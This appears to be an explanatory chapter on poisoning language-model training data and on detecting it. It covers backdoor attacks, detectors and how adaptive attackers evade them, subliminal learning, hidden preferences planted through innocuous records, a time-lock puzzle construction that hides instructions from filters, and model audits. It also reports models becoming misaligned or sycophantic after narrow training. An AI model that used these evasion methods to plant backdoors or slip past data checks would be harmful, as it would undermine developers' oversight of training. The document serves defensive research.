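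Removing toxic text can make a model behave worse, even when the removal is accurate. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies from 2025, by Maini and colleagues and by Kenneth Li and colleagues, in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies. A model can't recite a laboratory result it has never read, but it can still produce abuse using words it learned from harmless pages. Rathi and Radford add that a model trained without medicine is easy to teach when to refuse, because medical terms are unfamiliar to it. This is harder to teach for insults, because the model already knows the words they use.

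Developers can label abusive text instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues describe putting a quality marker in front of each training text, then using the marker for good text when running the finished model. The model still learns the bad material, and an attacker may be able to extract it. The method is therefore unsuitable for text about weapons research, but it is a reasonable option for abuse, which a model could produce even if it had never seen any.

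Word lists can also be used for censorship. *Position* (2026) points out that keyword rules can easily remove a particular fact or historical event, and that other developers who train on the filtered data may not know anything is missing. Publishing the list with the dataset, along with a count of the pages each word removed, would at least let them check.

### What a missed document costs

Removal works best when the unwanted text has a consistent form or distinctive vocabulary, and when missing a few documents does little harm. If a filter catches 95% of 5,000 unwanted documents, the harm from the 250 it misses depends on what they contain.

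| Content of the documents | What a filter can recognise | Likely effect of 250 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist science | technical terms | the model learns fragments of the subject |
| Card numbers | length and check digit | up to 250 cardholders remain at risk |
| Private stories without names | very little | the people described remain at risk |
| Abuse | some words, with many false alarms | hardly any change in the model's behaviour |
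| Poison for a simple backdoor | possibly nothing | the backdoor may work as planned |

In the first four rows, catching more documents reduces the harm roughly in proportion. That may not hold in the last row, because about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments described earlier, so removing the other 4,750 might not prevent one.

The misses that are tolerable in the first row may not remain so. Rathi and Radford suggest that very capable models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from material they find with a search tool. Rathi and Radford did not observe this in their own models, where filtering became more effective as model size increased.

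A virologist uses technical terms because colleagues need them to follow the paper, whereas someone planting poisoned text can avoid any word on a filter's list.

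## Finding poisoned examples among submissions

A detector can compare each record with the others and flag those that don't fit, without a list of forbidden words. This suits fine-tuning better than pretraining, because fine-tuning datasets are small enough for people to read the flagged records.

Suppose a company is training an assistant for gardeners and receives 5,000 question-and-answer pairs from contributors. Forty of the pairs are poisoned. Each has a question about the same invented flower and an answer that ends by praising teapots.

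### What fine-tuning services check

A service that hosts model fine-tuning may not catch such records. Most of the checks that services describe publicly concern format, such as Together AI's and AWS's rules on fields and speaker roles. Some services also check for harmful content. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it said it would screen customers' training data for unsafe material with its Moderation API and a GPT-4-based system.

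Praise for teapots is well formed and safe, so it would pass both kinds of check. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Outsiders can fine-tune that model only through a hosted service, so the researchers' examples must have passed whatever checks the service ran.

### Word counts and improbable text

The simplest detector counts how many records contain each word, then divides that by the count from a trusted collection of the same size, adding one to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. If "teapot" appears in 40 of the new answers and in 2 of the 5,000 that the company's own gardeners wrote, its score is 41/3, or about 14. The invented flower's name also appears in 40 new answers but in none of the gardeners' answers, so it scores 41.

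Many harmless words also score highly. A wet spring brings questions about slugs, and new varieties of rose have names that don't appear in the older answers. A trigger made of common words might not stand out. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) mentions a stricter filter that accepts only documents made up entirely of approved words. This would block submissions that mention the invented flower, but also harmless ones that name a new rose.

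Another detector looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability. It usually measures perplexity, which is exp(L), where L is the average surprise per token. Tyagi and colleagues use L to find private text. If every token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Adding one strange token with a probability of 1/100,000 raises it to 23. Adding the same token to a 200-token answer that also starts at 10 raises it only to 10.5, so a team looking for odd strings should examine the least likely tokens as well as the average.

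Filtering out text with high perplexity works best against early attacks on language models, which inserted a fixed word or string of characters as the trigger. It works less well when the trigger is a sentence style, because every word can look natural. Genuine typing errors and Latin plant names also raise perplexity. Spam often lowers it, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

### Distance from the other records

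An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the detectors work. The example here has four good records, A at (0, 2), B at (7, 2), C at (4, 1) and D at (4, 3). A fifth, poisoned record lies far from the others at (20, 2) in one version of the example and among them at (5, 2) in the other.

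Four common detectors measure how isolated each record is:

- The distance from the mean is high for records far from the average of all five.
- The distance to the nearest neighbour is high for records that have no others close by. In practice, programs often use the fifth-nearest or tenth-nearest neighbour.
- An *isolation forest* repeatedly picks one of the numbers at random and cuts the data at a random value, until every record is alone. It does this many times and flags the records that need the fewest cuts on average.
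- *Activation clustering* uses the numbers inside a model trained on the suspect data. It sorts the records into two groups and treats a much smaller group as suspicious.

| Measure for the poisoned record | At (20, 2) | At (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean | 13, the highest | 1, joint lowest |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 13, the highest | 1.4, joint lowest |
| Chance that one random cut on the first number isolates it | 65%, the highest | 0% |
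| Group when sorted into two | alone | with B, C and D |

All four detectors flag the poisoned record when it is far from the others. When it lies among them, all four instead flag record A, which is good but unusual. It might, for example, be the only question about carnivorous plants.

### Spectral signatures

Measuring distance works less well with hundreds of numbers per record, because ordinary variation in all of them can hide a difference in one direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a method that looks only along the direction in which the records vary most:

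1. Train a model on the suspect data and copy its internal vector h_i for each record.
2. Subtract the mean vector from every h_i.
3. Find v, the direction of length 1 along which these centred vectors vary most. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition does this.
4. Score each record by ((h_i − mean) · v)².
5. Remove the records with the highest scores and train a new model from scratch on the rest.

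In both versions, the five records above vary most along the first number, so v is (1, 0). With the poisoned record at (20, 2), the mean is (7, 2) and the record's score is ((20 − 7) × 1 + (2 − 2) × 0)², or 169. With it at (5, 2), the mean is (4, 2) and the record's score is 1.

| Record | Score with poison at (20, 2) | Score with poison at (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 16 |
| B | 0 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 0 |
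| D | 9 | 0 |
| Poisoned | 169 | 1 |

Removing the top record eliminates the poison in the first case, but in the second it deletes A and leaves the poison in the training set.

Tran and colleagues expected backdoors to resemble the first case. A trigger predicts the attacker's chosen answer by itself, so training strongly favours representing it prominently in the model. That pushes the poisoned records away from the rest. In their tests, the method found nothing when they applied it to the raw images instead of the model's internal vectors.

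#### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here the two μ are the groups' mean vectors, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and σ is an upper limit on either group's standard deviation in any direction. If 10% of the records are poisoned, the condition requires the means to be at least 7.7σ apart. For the 40 poisoned gardening records, which make up 0.8%, it requires a gap of at least 27σ. The method may still work with a smaller gap, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The formula requires a larger gap for rare poison, which is harder to find because a few records have little effect on the direction of greatest variation.

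"Separates" also allows some errors. It means that, for some threshold, less than a fraction ε of the good records fall above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones fall below it. In the gardening set, nearly 40 good records could fall above the threshold, about as many as there are poisoned records.

#### Results on images

The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean images for each of ten labels. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 images that carried a small mark and a wrong label. In nine of the 16 results in their main table, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst result, 57 of 250 remained, but the mark triggered the wrong label in only 2.0% of tests on the new model, down from 74.2% and close to the 1.2% for a model trained on clean images.

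The algorithm removed many good images to achieve this. The team doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the algorithm removes images from every label. The number it removes from each is 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned images the team expects. With a maximum of 250, that is 375 images from each of ten labels, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of those are good, which is 7% of the dataset. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, but a small fine-tuning set might not have that much data to spare.

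Gardening answers also don't have labels like "bird" or "cat", so a team can group them by topic instead and run the method on each group. If it runs the method on all the answers together, the direction of greatest variation may be the difference between questions about lawns and questions about houseplants.

Spectral signatures have performed far worse against other attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and even specified the category to examine. The detector flagged 135 images in each set. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of categories, and nearly half of them for the best pair. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 17. The internal vectors of the poisoned and clean images barely separated, as in the second version of the five-record example.

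Attacks can also succeed when little of the data is poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of computer code, reports that every attack configuration tested worked 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. At 1%, the proof requires a gap of more than 24σ.

### Attackers who know the filter

All these detectors assume that poisoned records differ measurably from clean ones. eCampusOntario's textbook page *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* gives the usual justification, correctly noting that poisoned samples must differ from the rest of the data to influence the model. But a detector may not measure the way in which they differ. The gardening answers differ from the others by linking a flower to teapots, which a detector that measures average word probability may miss.

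The assumption also doesn't cover missing records, and a program that scores each record can't flag one that someone has removed. Fendley and colleagues note that nearly all poisoning research covers added or replaced text, and that little of it examines attacks that delete text or whole records.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018; journal version Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2021) was an early demonstration that attackers can exploit the assumption. The researchers tested five detectors, including ones based on distance from the mean, distance to the nearest neighbours and singular value decomposition. The detectors defeated every existing attack tested, but none of those attacks was designed to avoid detection.

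Koh and colleagues then designed three attacks that took the detectors into account. The attacker could add poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data, and each detector discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. A spam filter's error rate still rose from 3% to 24%, and a film review classifier's rose from 12% to 29%.

The detectors can miss poisoned records partly because they judge records individually, while an attacker can plan them as a group. Several poisoned records close together are one another's nearest neighbours, so a nearest-neighbour detector treats them as normal. Removing near-duplicates before running the detector prevents the simplest version of this attack.

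The attacks targeted simple linear classifiers, and the attacker could study the clean training data. A stranger who submits gardening questions usually knows less. Even so, a detector's success against published attacks is weak evidence that it will stop someone who has read the same papers and tested submissions on a copy of the detector.

#### Guarantees under stated conditions

Steinhardt and colleagues tried to avoid this guessing game by calculating the damage that any attack could do, including attacks nobody has invented yet. They considered a developer who removes outliers and then trains a classifier. The worst possible error is approximately limited by

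min over θ of [ L_clean(θ) + ε × max loss(θ, record) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L_clean is the average loss (the error measure that training minimises) on the clean data, and ε is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. The maximum is taken over every record that could pass the filter. A good filter therefore lowers the limit by leaving the attacker only records that can't do much harm.

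The calculation holds under three conditions. The loss must be convex, which roughly means that training can't get stuck in a false minimum. The dataset must be large enough for errors in training to match errors in use, and the filter must not remove much important clean data.

The researchers tested two versions of a filter that removes records far from the centre of their class. One version used the true centres, which a real developer would not know. The other calculated the centres from the data, including the poisoned records.

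| Dataset | Centres used | Poison added | Highest error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | true | 30% | 4% (limit: 7%) |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | calculated | 30% | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | true | 30% | 4% (limit: 10%) |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | calculated | 30% | 22% |
| Film reviews | true | 3% | 23% |

With the true centres, the filter protected both image datasets well. When it calculated the centres from the data, the attacker could move them to change which records passed. Smaller amounts of poison, up to 5%, could not do this effectively, and the image datasets remained safe. A team can avoid much of the problem by fitting its detector on records it trusts. The gardening company, for example, could use its own gardeners' answers.

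The film reviews were vulnerable even when the defence used the true centres. They contained almost 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was favourable, so the attacker had many ways to write a harmful record that passed. Gardening answers resemble film reviews more than handwritten digits, so they may be vulnerable in the same way.

These guarantees don't extend to fine-tuning a language model, because its loss isn't convex. They also cover only the overall error, which a backdoor hardly changes. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the calculation for comparing defences at the design stage, since it requires clean data that a developer wouldn't have in practice.

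### A test on contributed questions and answers

A recent test is much closer to the gardening company's situation. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies poisoned contributions that make a model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. With only 50 poisoned contributions, one model reproduced 8.8% of those questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Poisoning had little effect on the models' measured usefulness.

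The researchers mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 good ones containing mathematics problems and tried to find the poison with four methods. Three were anomaly detectors for text:

- CVDD learns several vectors that describe normal text and flags whatever is far from them.
- DATE trains a model on artificial exercises about words and passages, then flags text on which it does badly.
- SIK converts embeddings into a simpler form and looks for isolated records.

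After duplicates were removed, each detector ran on the questions alone, the answers alone and the complete pairs. It flagged the most unusual 2%, which matched the true share of poisoned examples. A real team wouldn't know that share, so this choice made detection easier than it would be in practice.

The fourth method was an LLM judge that read each pair and decided whether to keep it. It checked that the pair suited the task, answered the question, was safe, exposed no private information and contained no attempt to bypass safeguards. To guard against planted instructions, the prompt told the judge not to obey anything in the pair.

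The paper gives precision and recall, which can be used to calculate the number of records. For example, CVDD had a recall of 0.388 on answers. Removing duplicates left 98 distinct poisoned answers, so CVDD caught 38 of them.

| Method | Poison caught | Poison missed | Good records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD, answers | 38 | 60 | 65 |
| CVDD, pairs | 14 | 84 | 89 |
| LLM judge, pairs | 4 | 94 | about 230 |
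| SIK, answers | 2 | 96 | about 100 |
| DATE, questions | 2 | 3 | about 100 |
| The other five combinations | 0 | all | about 100 each |

The best F1 was 0.378, for CVDD on answers. Five of the ten combinations found nothing. (The paper's text says that most of them found nothing, but its table shows exactly half.)

The LLM judge did no better than chance. It rejected about 235 records, and the same number chosen at random would have included four or five poisoned ones. This is less surprising given that none of the judge's five criteria described the attack, and the poisoned records were safe and looked like ordinary material on the right subject.

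DATE's recall of 0.40 on questions, the highest in the paper's table, is misleading because only five distinct poisoned questions remained after duplicates were removed, and DATE found two of them. Removing duplicates also removed evidence, since 100 records that share five questions might have attracted attention through repetition alone.

Furukawa and Oprea also tested a defence that doesn't depend on finding the poison. They trained the models to predict only the answers, with the questions kept as context. For one model with 100 poisoned records, the share of other people's questions that it revealed fell from 6.5% to 1.7%, compared with 1.2% without poison. The defence helps because this attack was designed to extract the questions. It wouldn't stop poisoned answers from changing what a model says, such as by teaching it to praise teapots.

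### Uses that remain

CVDD performs poorly as a filter, but its results could still help a reviewer. Someone who read the 103 answers it flagged would find 38 poisoned ones, whereas 103 answers chosen at random would contain about two. If several of the poisoned answers came from the same contributor, the team could quarantine everything else that person had sent.

Deleting the flagged records without reading them would be much less effective, because it would leave 60 poisoned records in the training set, more than the 50 that were enough to increase leakage in the earlier experiment. It would also destroy the evidence of the attack.

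Simple detectors work well against attackers who don't try to hide. If someone submits 400 slightly different advertisements for greenhouse heaters, a word count will find them easily. A nearest-neighbour detector that looks for isolated records may miss them because they are close together, so the team should also look for unusually dense groups.

Finding honest labelling mistakes is an even better use of the detector, because people who mislabel data by accident don't adapt to evade it. Suppose a contributor labels a photograph "daffodil", but nine of the ten most similar photographs are labelled "tulip". eCampusOntario describes a method from 2018 that changes a label automatically when enough similar examples share a different one. Asking a person to confirm the change is safer, since the photograph may show a rare daffodil that looks like a tulip.

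The team can rank records better by combining several detectors, because each detects different things. A record can go near the top of the list if any one detector gives it a high score. Averaging the scores could hide a record that only one detector scores highly. For example, a word counter might be the only detector that flags the invented flower.

Reviewers also need some records chosen at random, or they will see only the kinds of poison that the detectors can already find. In the mathematics dataset, a random sample of 50 would contain about one poisoned record. The reviewer would find it difficult to recognise if its question and answer were both sensible.

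## When no single record looks wrong

A reviewer who reads enough gardening answers may eventually notice the teapots. Some datasets change how a model behaves even though none of their records mentions the behaviour, so a reviewer has no such clue to find.

### Preferences carried by numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described a clear case in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. The journal Nature published a later version in April 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

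1. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which tells it that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. In the original experiment, this filter removed 23–38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).
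4. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. It never receives the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

The student often names the teacher's animal. In one series about wolves, the share of answers that named a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the best training settings. The effect didn't appear for every animal, and there was none for dolphins.

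In the original work, the effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student models shared a starting point. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Transfer* that when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, the Qwen model picked up almost none of the preference.

A theorem helps explain why. Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on any output from the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, provided both started from the same model. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, stress that this holds whatever the output is about. A simplified version takes a few lines. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small vector d. The teacher's outputs then differ by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each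 parameter. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJd, and

d · (JᵀJd) = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The product can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student built from another model, because its J is different.

The theorem covers teachers whose parameters have changed, but many of the experiments changed only the teacher's prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. In its tests, students trained on a steered teacher's output always learned the vector, though the preference didn't always show in their answers.

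#### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size is set by the *rank*. With the standard system prompt, the wolf preference was 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Training all the weights removed the effect, as did many changes of system prompt between training and testing. At rank 32, the preference fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers tested the student with no system prompt.

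They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA and an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Later evidence casts doubt on the LoRA claim. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) produced the effect without LoRA by training only the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. It appeared even in Llama 3 models, which had shown almost no effect under the usual method.

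### Narrow data with broad effects

A model can also learn more from human-written data than the facts it contains. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that a model trained on bird names behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did not notice at first that the names were archaic. A birdwatching club that typed up an old field guide could cause the same problem, and every record would pass a check against the book.

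Other experiments by Betley and colleagues had more serious results. Training on code with security flaws made models misbehave in conversations that weren't about code. Training on a set of facts about Hitler led a model to adopt his persona, though no single fact needed to be harmful.

Good data can change a model's behaviour too. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to hostile prompts. The rate was 40.8% before fine-tuning, 45.4% after training on flawed code and 47.9% after training on secure code. These differences are small, but they don't support the idea that removing the flawed code would have fixed the problem.

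### Eleven defences against a hidden preference

Draganov and colleagues tested whether data checks can stop such effects in an ordinary instruction dataset. They produced versions of Alpaca's 52,000 records with short, unremarkable answers that favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom without mentioning them. One record contains the question of who wrote *Jane Eyre* and the correct answer.

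They trained four students: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. They then asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. Success is the share of answers that named the target. Unlike the number sequences, these records worked on students from other model families. The table gives averages over 16 runs, one for each combination of student and target.

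| Defence | Poisoned records removed | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 51% |
| Random deletion | 10% | 56% |
| Word counts, compared with ordinary Alpaca answers | 4–5% | 52% |
| Word counts, compared with a clean version of the same dataset | 4–5% | 53% |
| LLM judge that first looks for suspicious themes | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| LLM judge told the target and the method | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
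| Another model paraphrases every answer | none | 36% |

After training on clean data, the students named the target in only about 0.3% of answers.

Success was slightly higher with random deletion, a control, than with no defence. Differences of five points can therefore be noise, so paraphrasing is the only defence in the table with a clear effect. Even so, with GPT-4.1 as the student, paraphrasing cut success from 80% to 44% for Catholicism but left it at 44% for the United Kingdom. Many answers were too short to change much (the paraphrasing model turned "Charlotte Bronte" into "By Charlotte Bronte"), so the test provides little evidence about longer text.

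The judge given the target mostly removed records distantly connected to it. The judge without that information flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, a higher share than in any poisoned dataset.

The researchers tested the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 mini, where the attack's average success rate was 63% with no defence. Activation clustering, spectral signatures, an isolation forest and SPECTRE, a relative of spectral signatures, left it between 50% and 63%. A classifier trained on poisoned records for the same four targets, which a real defender wouldn't have, lowered it to 32%. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin but left success at 34–56% for the other three targets.

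#### The same checks on older attacks

The word counter and the judge both caught every poisoned record in an older dataset that used a strange word as its trigger. When told what to look for, both also caught all the records meant to produce the Hitler persona. In another dataset from Betley and colleagues, about Israeli dishes, only the judge caught the poisoned records, and it caught all of them.

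Draganov and colleagues also rebuilt two attacks that hide an answer in the choice between harmless phrases. A judge given the full code caught all 1,035 examples of each attack and kept all 1,035 good records. A judge can apply the rule behind these attacks to one record at a time, but the hidden preference apparently has no such rule, or at least none that anyone has found.

### What the test leaves open

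Every record in the main datasets came from the biased source. This is realistic for a company that buys its whole fine-tuning set from one vendor, but less so for a company with many contributors. It also disadvantaged spectral signatures and the isolation forest, because the datasets had no clean majority for the poison to differ from. The researchers also ran spectral signatures on general sentence embeddings instead of the vectors of a model trained on the suspect data.

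The researchers mostly planted sentiments, but in a smaller test, training on 5,000 records made a Llama model claim to be conscious in 56% of answers, compared with 16% after training on clean data. They also planted a preference that appeared mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan, and it survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. They did not test other goals, such as making a model write worse code, or other kinds of training, and no human reviewers formally examined the data. The strength of the effect was hard to predict. One Reagan dataset had a success rate of 96% on Qwen3 and 6% on Gemma 4.

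Ordinary tests sometimes revealed the poisoning. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% after training on clean answers from Gemma 3 and 23–36% after training on poisoned ones. The gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 had written the answers (70% against 56–63%). A team would notice the drop only if it had a clean version of the dataset to compare with.

#### Share and number

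In a separate experiment with Gemma 3, 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Doubling the number of poisoned records made no difference when their share stayed at 40%. The success of the backdoors described earlier depended on the number of poisoned records and hardly at all on their share.

Neither study tested why, but a likely reason is that clean records lack a backdoor's trigger and so hardly weaken it. A general preference has no trigger. It seems to come from a slight tilt in thousands of ordinary answers, so every clean answer to a similar question reduces the average tilt. If the poisoned records tilt the answers by b and make up a share s of the data, the average tilt is s × b, whatever the size of the dataset.

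Capping each supplier's share of a dataset helps against hidden preferences but does little against backdoors. Suppose the cap is 5% of a dataset of 100,000 records. The average tilt from one biased supplier is then at most a twentieth of what it would be if that supplier had provided everything. But the supplier can still provide 5,000 records, 20 times the 250 that were enough for a simple backdoor. Limiting each supplier to 50 records would require a cap of 0.05% and at least 2,000 suppliers.

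Nobody has established a share at which hidden preferences become harmless. Any cap also fails if one supplier opens several accounts.

### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that some filtering problems have no efficient solution. Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts before they reach a language model, and it makes four assumptions:

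- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Its builders can test the model with prompts, but the filter can't use the model's weights.
- It must accept nearly all prompts from some harmless source, and that source must be varied.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A *time-lock puzzle* is quick to create but slow to solve. The standard version takes a number, squares it t times and keeps only the remainder after dividing by N, the product of two secret primes. For example, suppose N is 77, the starting number is 2 and t is 10. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2¹⁰. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace that exponent with its remainder after dividing by 6 × 10, which is 4, and immediately get 2⁴ = 16. Anyone else has to do the ten squarings one after another. When N is huge, nobody knows a faster way to do it without the primes, and cryptographers assume none exists.

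The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction. A language model uses random numbers to choose each word it writes. An attacker can generate a prompt with the puzzle in place of those numbers, because the puzzle looks just as random. The model under attack works back from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

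Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is artificial. They show that such models can exist, which rules out a fast filter that works for every model, but they don't show that any current model behaves this way. A second theorem covers filters on a model's answers and holds even if the filter has more time than the model. It assumes that the filter cannot directly measure whether an answer is harmful.

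Neither theorem covers training data. To extend the result, someone would have to show several further things:

- Ordinary training can extract what the records hide and turn it into behaviour. In the proof, a model built for the purpose does this.
- The poisoned records remain indistinguishable from clean ones when the filter examines the whole dataset together.
- The effect survives the developer's own choices, such as which model to train and what other data to mix in.

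The assumption about computing power would easily apply here too, because screening a dataset usually takes far less computing power than training on it. But a developer can use more, and a trial training run is itself a kind of filter. *Phantom Transfer* shows only that particular filters failed, which is consistent with such a theorem but is not evidence for it.

### What can reveal the effect

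#### Provenance and independent suppliers

Records about *Jane Eyre* contain no sign of a preference for the United Kingdom, so a team should ask the supplier which model wrote them and what instructions it had, especially if that model is related to the one the team plans to train. Using several models to write the data only partly helps. When Draganov and colleagues mixed answers from two teacher models with the same bias, the success rate for passing on that bias was still 22–44%.

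Provenance also has to cover who selected the records. Hu, Koyejo and Potts describe a method that only picks which genuine records to include, without changing their text. They used it to choose 25,000 pairs, each with an honest origin, from 740,000 in a public set of ranked answers. All five models trained on those pairs became more sycophantic than models trained on a random selection.

Another defence requires knowing who supplied each record. Narang and colleagues train a separate model on each supplier's data, have the models write new answers together, and keep only the changes the models agree on. They then train a fresh model on those answers. In one test, all four datasets taught a model to classify requests, and three also taught bad medical advice. The final model classified about 87% of requests correctly, up from 66% before training, and gave bad medical advice in at most 5%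 of answers.

The method requires an extra training run per supplier, and the researchers built the datasets themselves. Real suppliers may share a bias, for instance because they all use the same chatbot. One company posing as several could also create false agreement.

#### Comparing whole datasets

Hu, Koyejo and Potts's program, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that best explains a dataset, meaning the one that makes the answers most probable under the untrained student model. If a prompted copy of the same model wrote the answers, the true prompt should make them most probable on average. SALVE first finds a set of vectors that makes the answers more probable, then has the model put the vectors into words and keeps the sentences that work best.

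On number sequences from teacher models biased towards cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A method that had GPT-5.4 mini examine examples and propose prompts never named the right animal. When the researchers diluted the data, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same share of teacher data as the student model began to show the preference. SALVE was less reliable when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector, because a short text can't express every change to a model.

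Wang and colleagues use a simpler method in *From Data to Behavior*. They average the model's internal vectors over the dataset, add the average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and check whether the answers change. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
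| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The prediction had the right direction for three of the four targets but badly underestimated the effect for Reagan. The researchers also tried several strengths and reported the best result, which a team couldn't do without knowing the answer. Still, the panda test took 449 seconds, compared with 2,519 for training, and keyword searches and a GPT-4o judge had found nothing. The method is a quick first check for preferences that a team has already thought to test for.

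#### Trial training runs

A team can train a copy of its model on part of a delivery and compare it with a copy trained on trusted data. The trial has to resemble the real training run closely. In the wolf experiment, a trial at rank 4 would have found almost nothing, although the same data had a strong effect at rank 32. Using a different system prompt or base model can also hide the effect. A small sample can hide it too, since most demonstrations have used tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

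The team must also decide what to ask the trial model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that training can shift traits other than the teacher's own, so a test for one expected preference may miss the change that occurred.

To find the trait without having to guess it, Egan and colleagues train the same model separately on several datasets from one source and look for a change that is nearly the same every time. In the simplest case, they score each direction of change by dividing its mean by its variance. Suppose three trial runs improve a useful skill by 2, 6 and 10 units and shift a hidden preference by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The skill scores 6 / 10.7, or about 0.6, while the preference, though the smaller change, scores 1 / 0.027, or about 37.

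The researchers' datasets ranged from number lists to news summaries. Removing the steady change from a trained model removed its preference for a favourite animal without harming its performance. Exaggerating the change made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so the researchers could identify the trait. They tested only animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model, and they have not tried traits that need a trigger. A team using this method would also need several varied datasets from the same source.

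#### Audits of the trained model

Draganov and colleagues audited the models that had learned to favour Reagan. They asked each one four direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and a GPT-5 judge decided whether something seemed wrong. They also used Petri, a tool in which one language model interviews another and a judge rates the conversation from 0 to 10. They used a clean Gemma 3 model for comparison.

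| Model | Direct questions: something seemed wrong | Same test, preference needs a trigger | Petri: needs attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 10% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% | 6.8 |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% | 7.8 |
| Clean Gemma 3 | 30% | 10% | 6.4 |

Direct questions worked well for the plain preference but falsely flagged the clean model 30% of the time. The judge usually failed to identify what was wrong. Its output mentioned Reagan in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30% of those of Gemma 3 and none of those of the other models. Petri's scores for the poisoned models barely differed from those for the clean one, except perhaps for OLMo 2.

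When the preference needed a trigger, direct questions failed for three of the four models. For the fourth, Gemma 3, they raised suspicion in 80% of audits but never identified a backdoor. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance.

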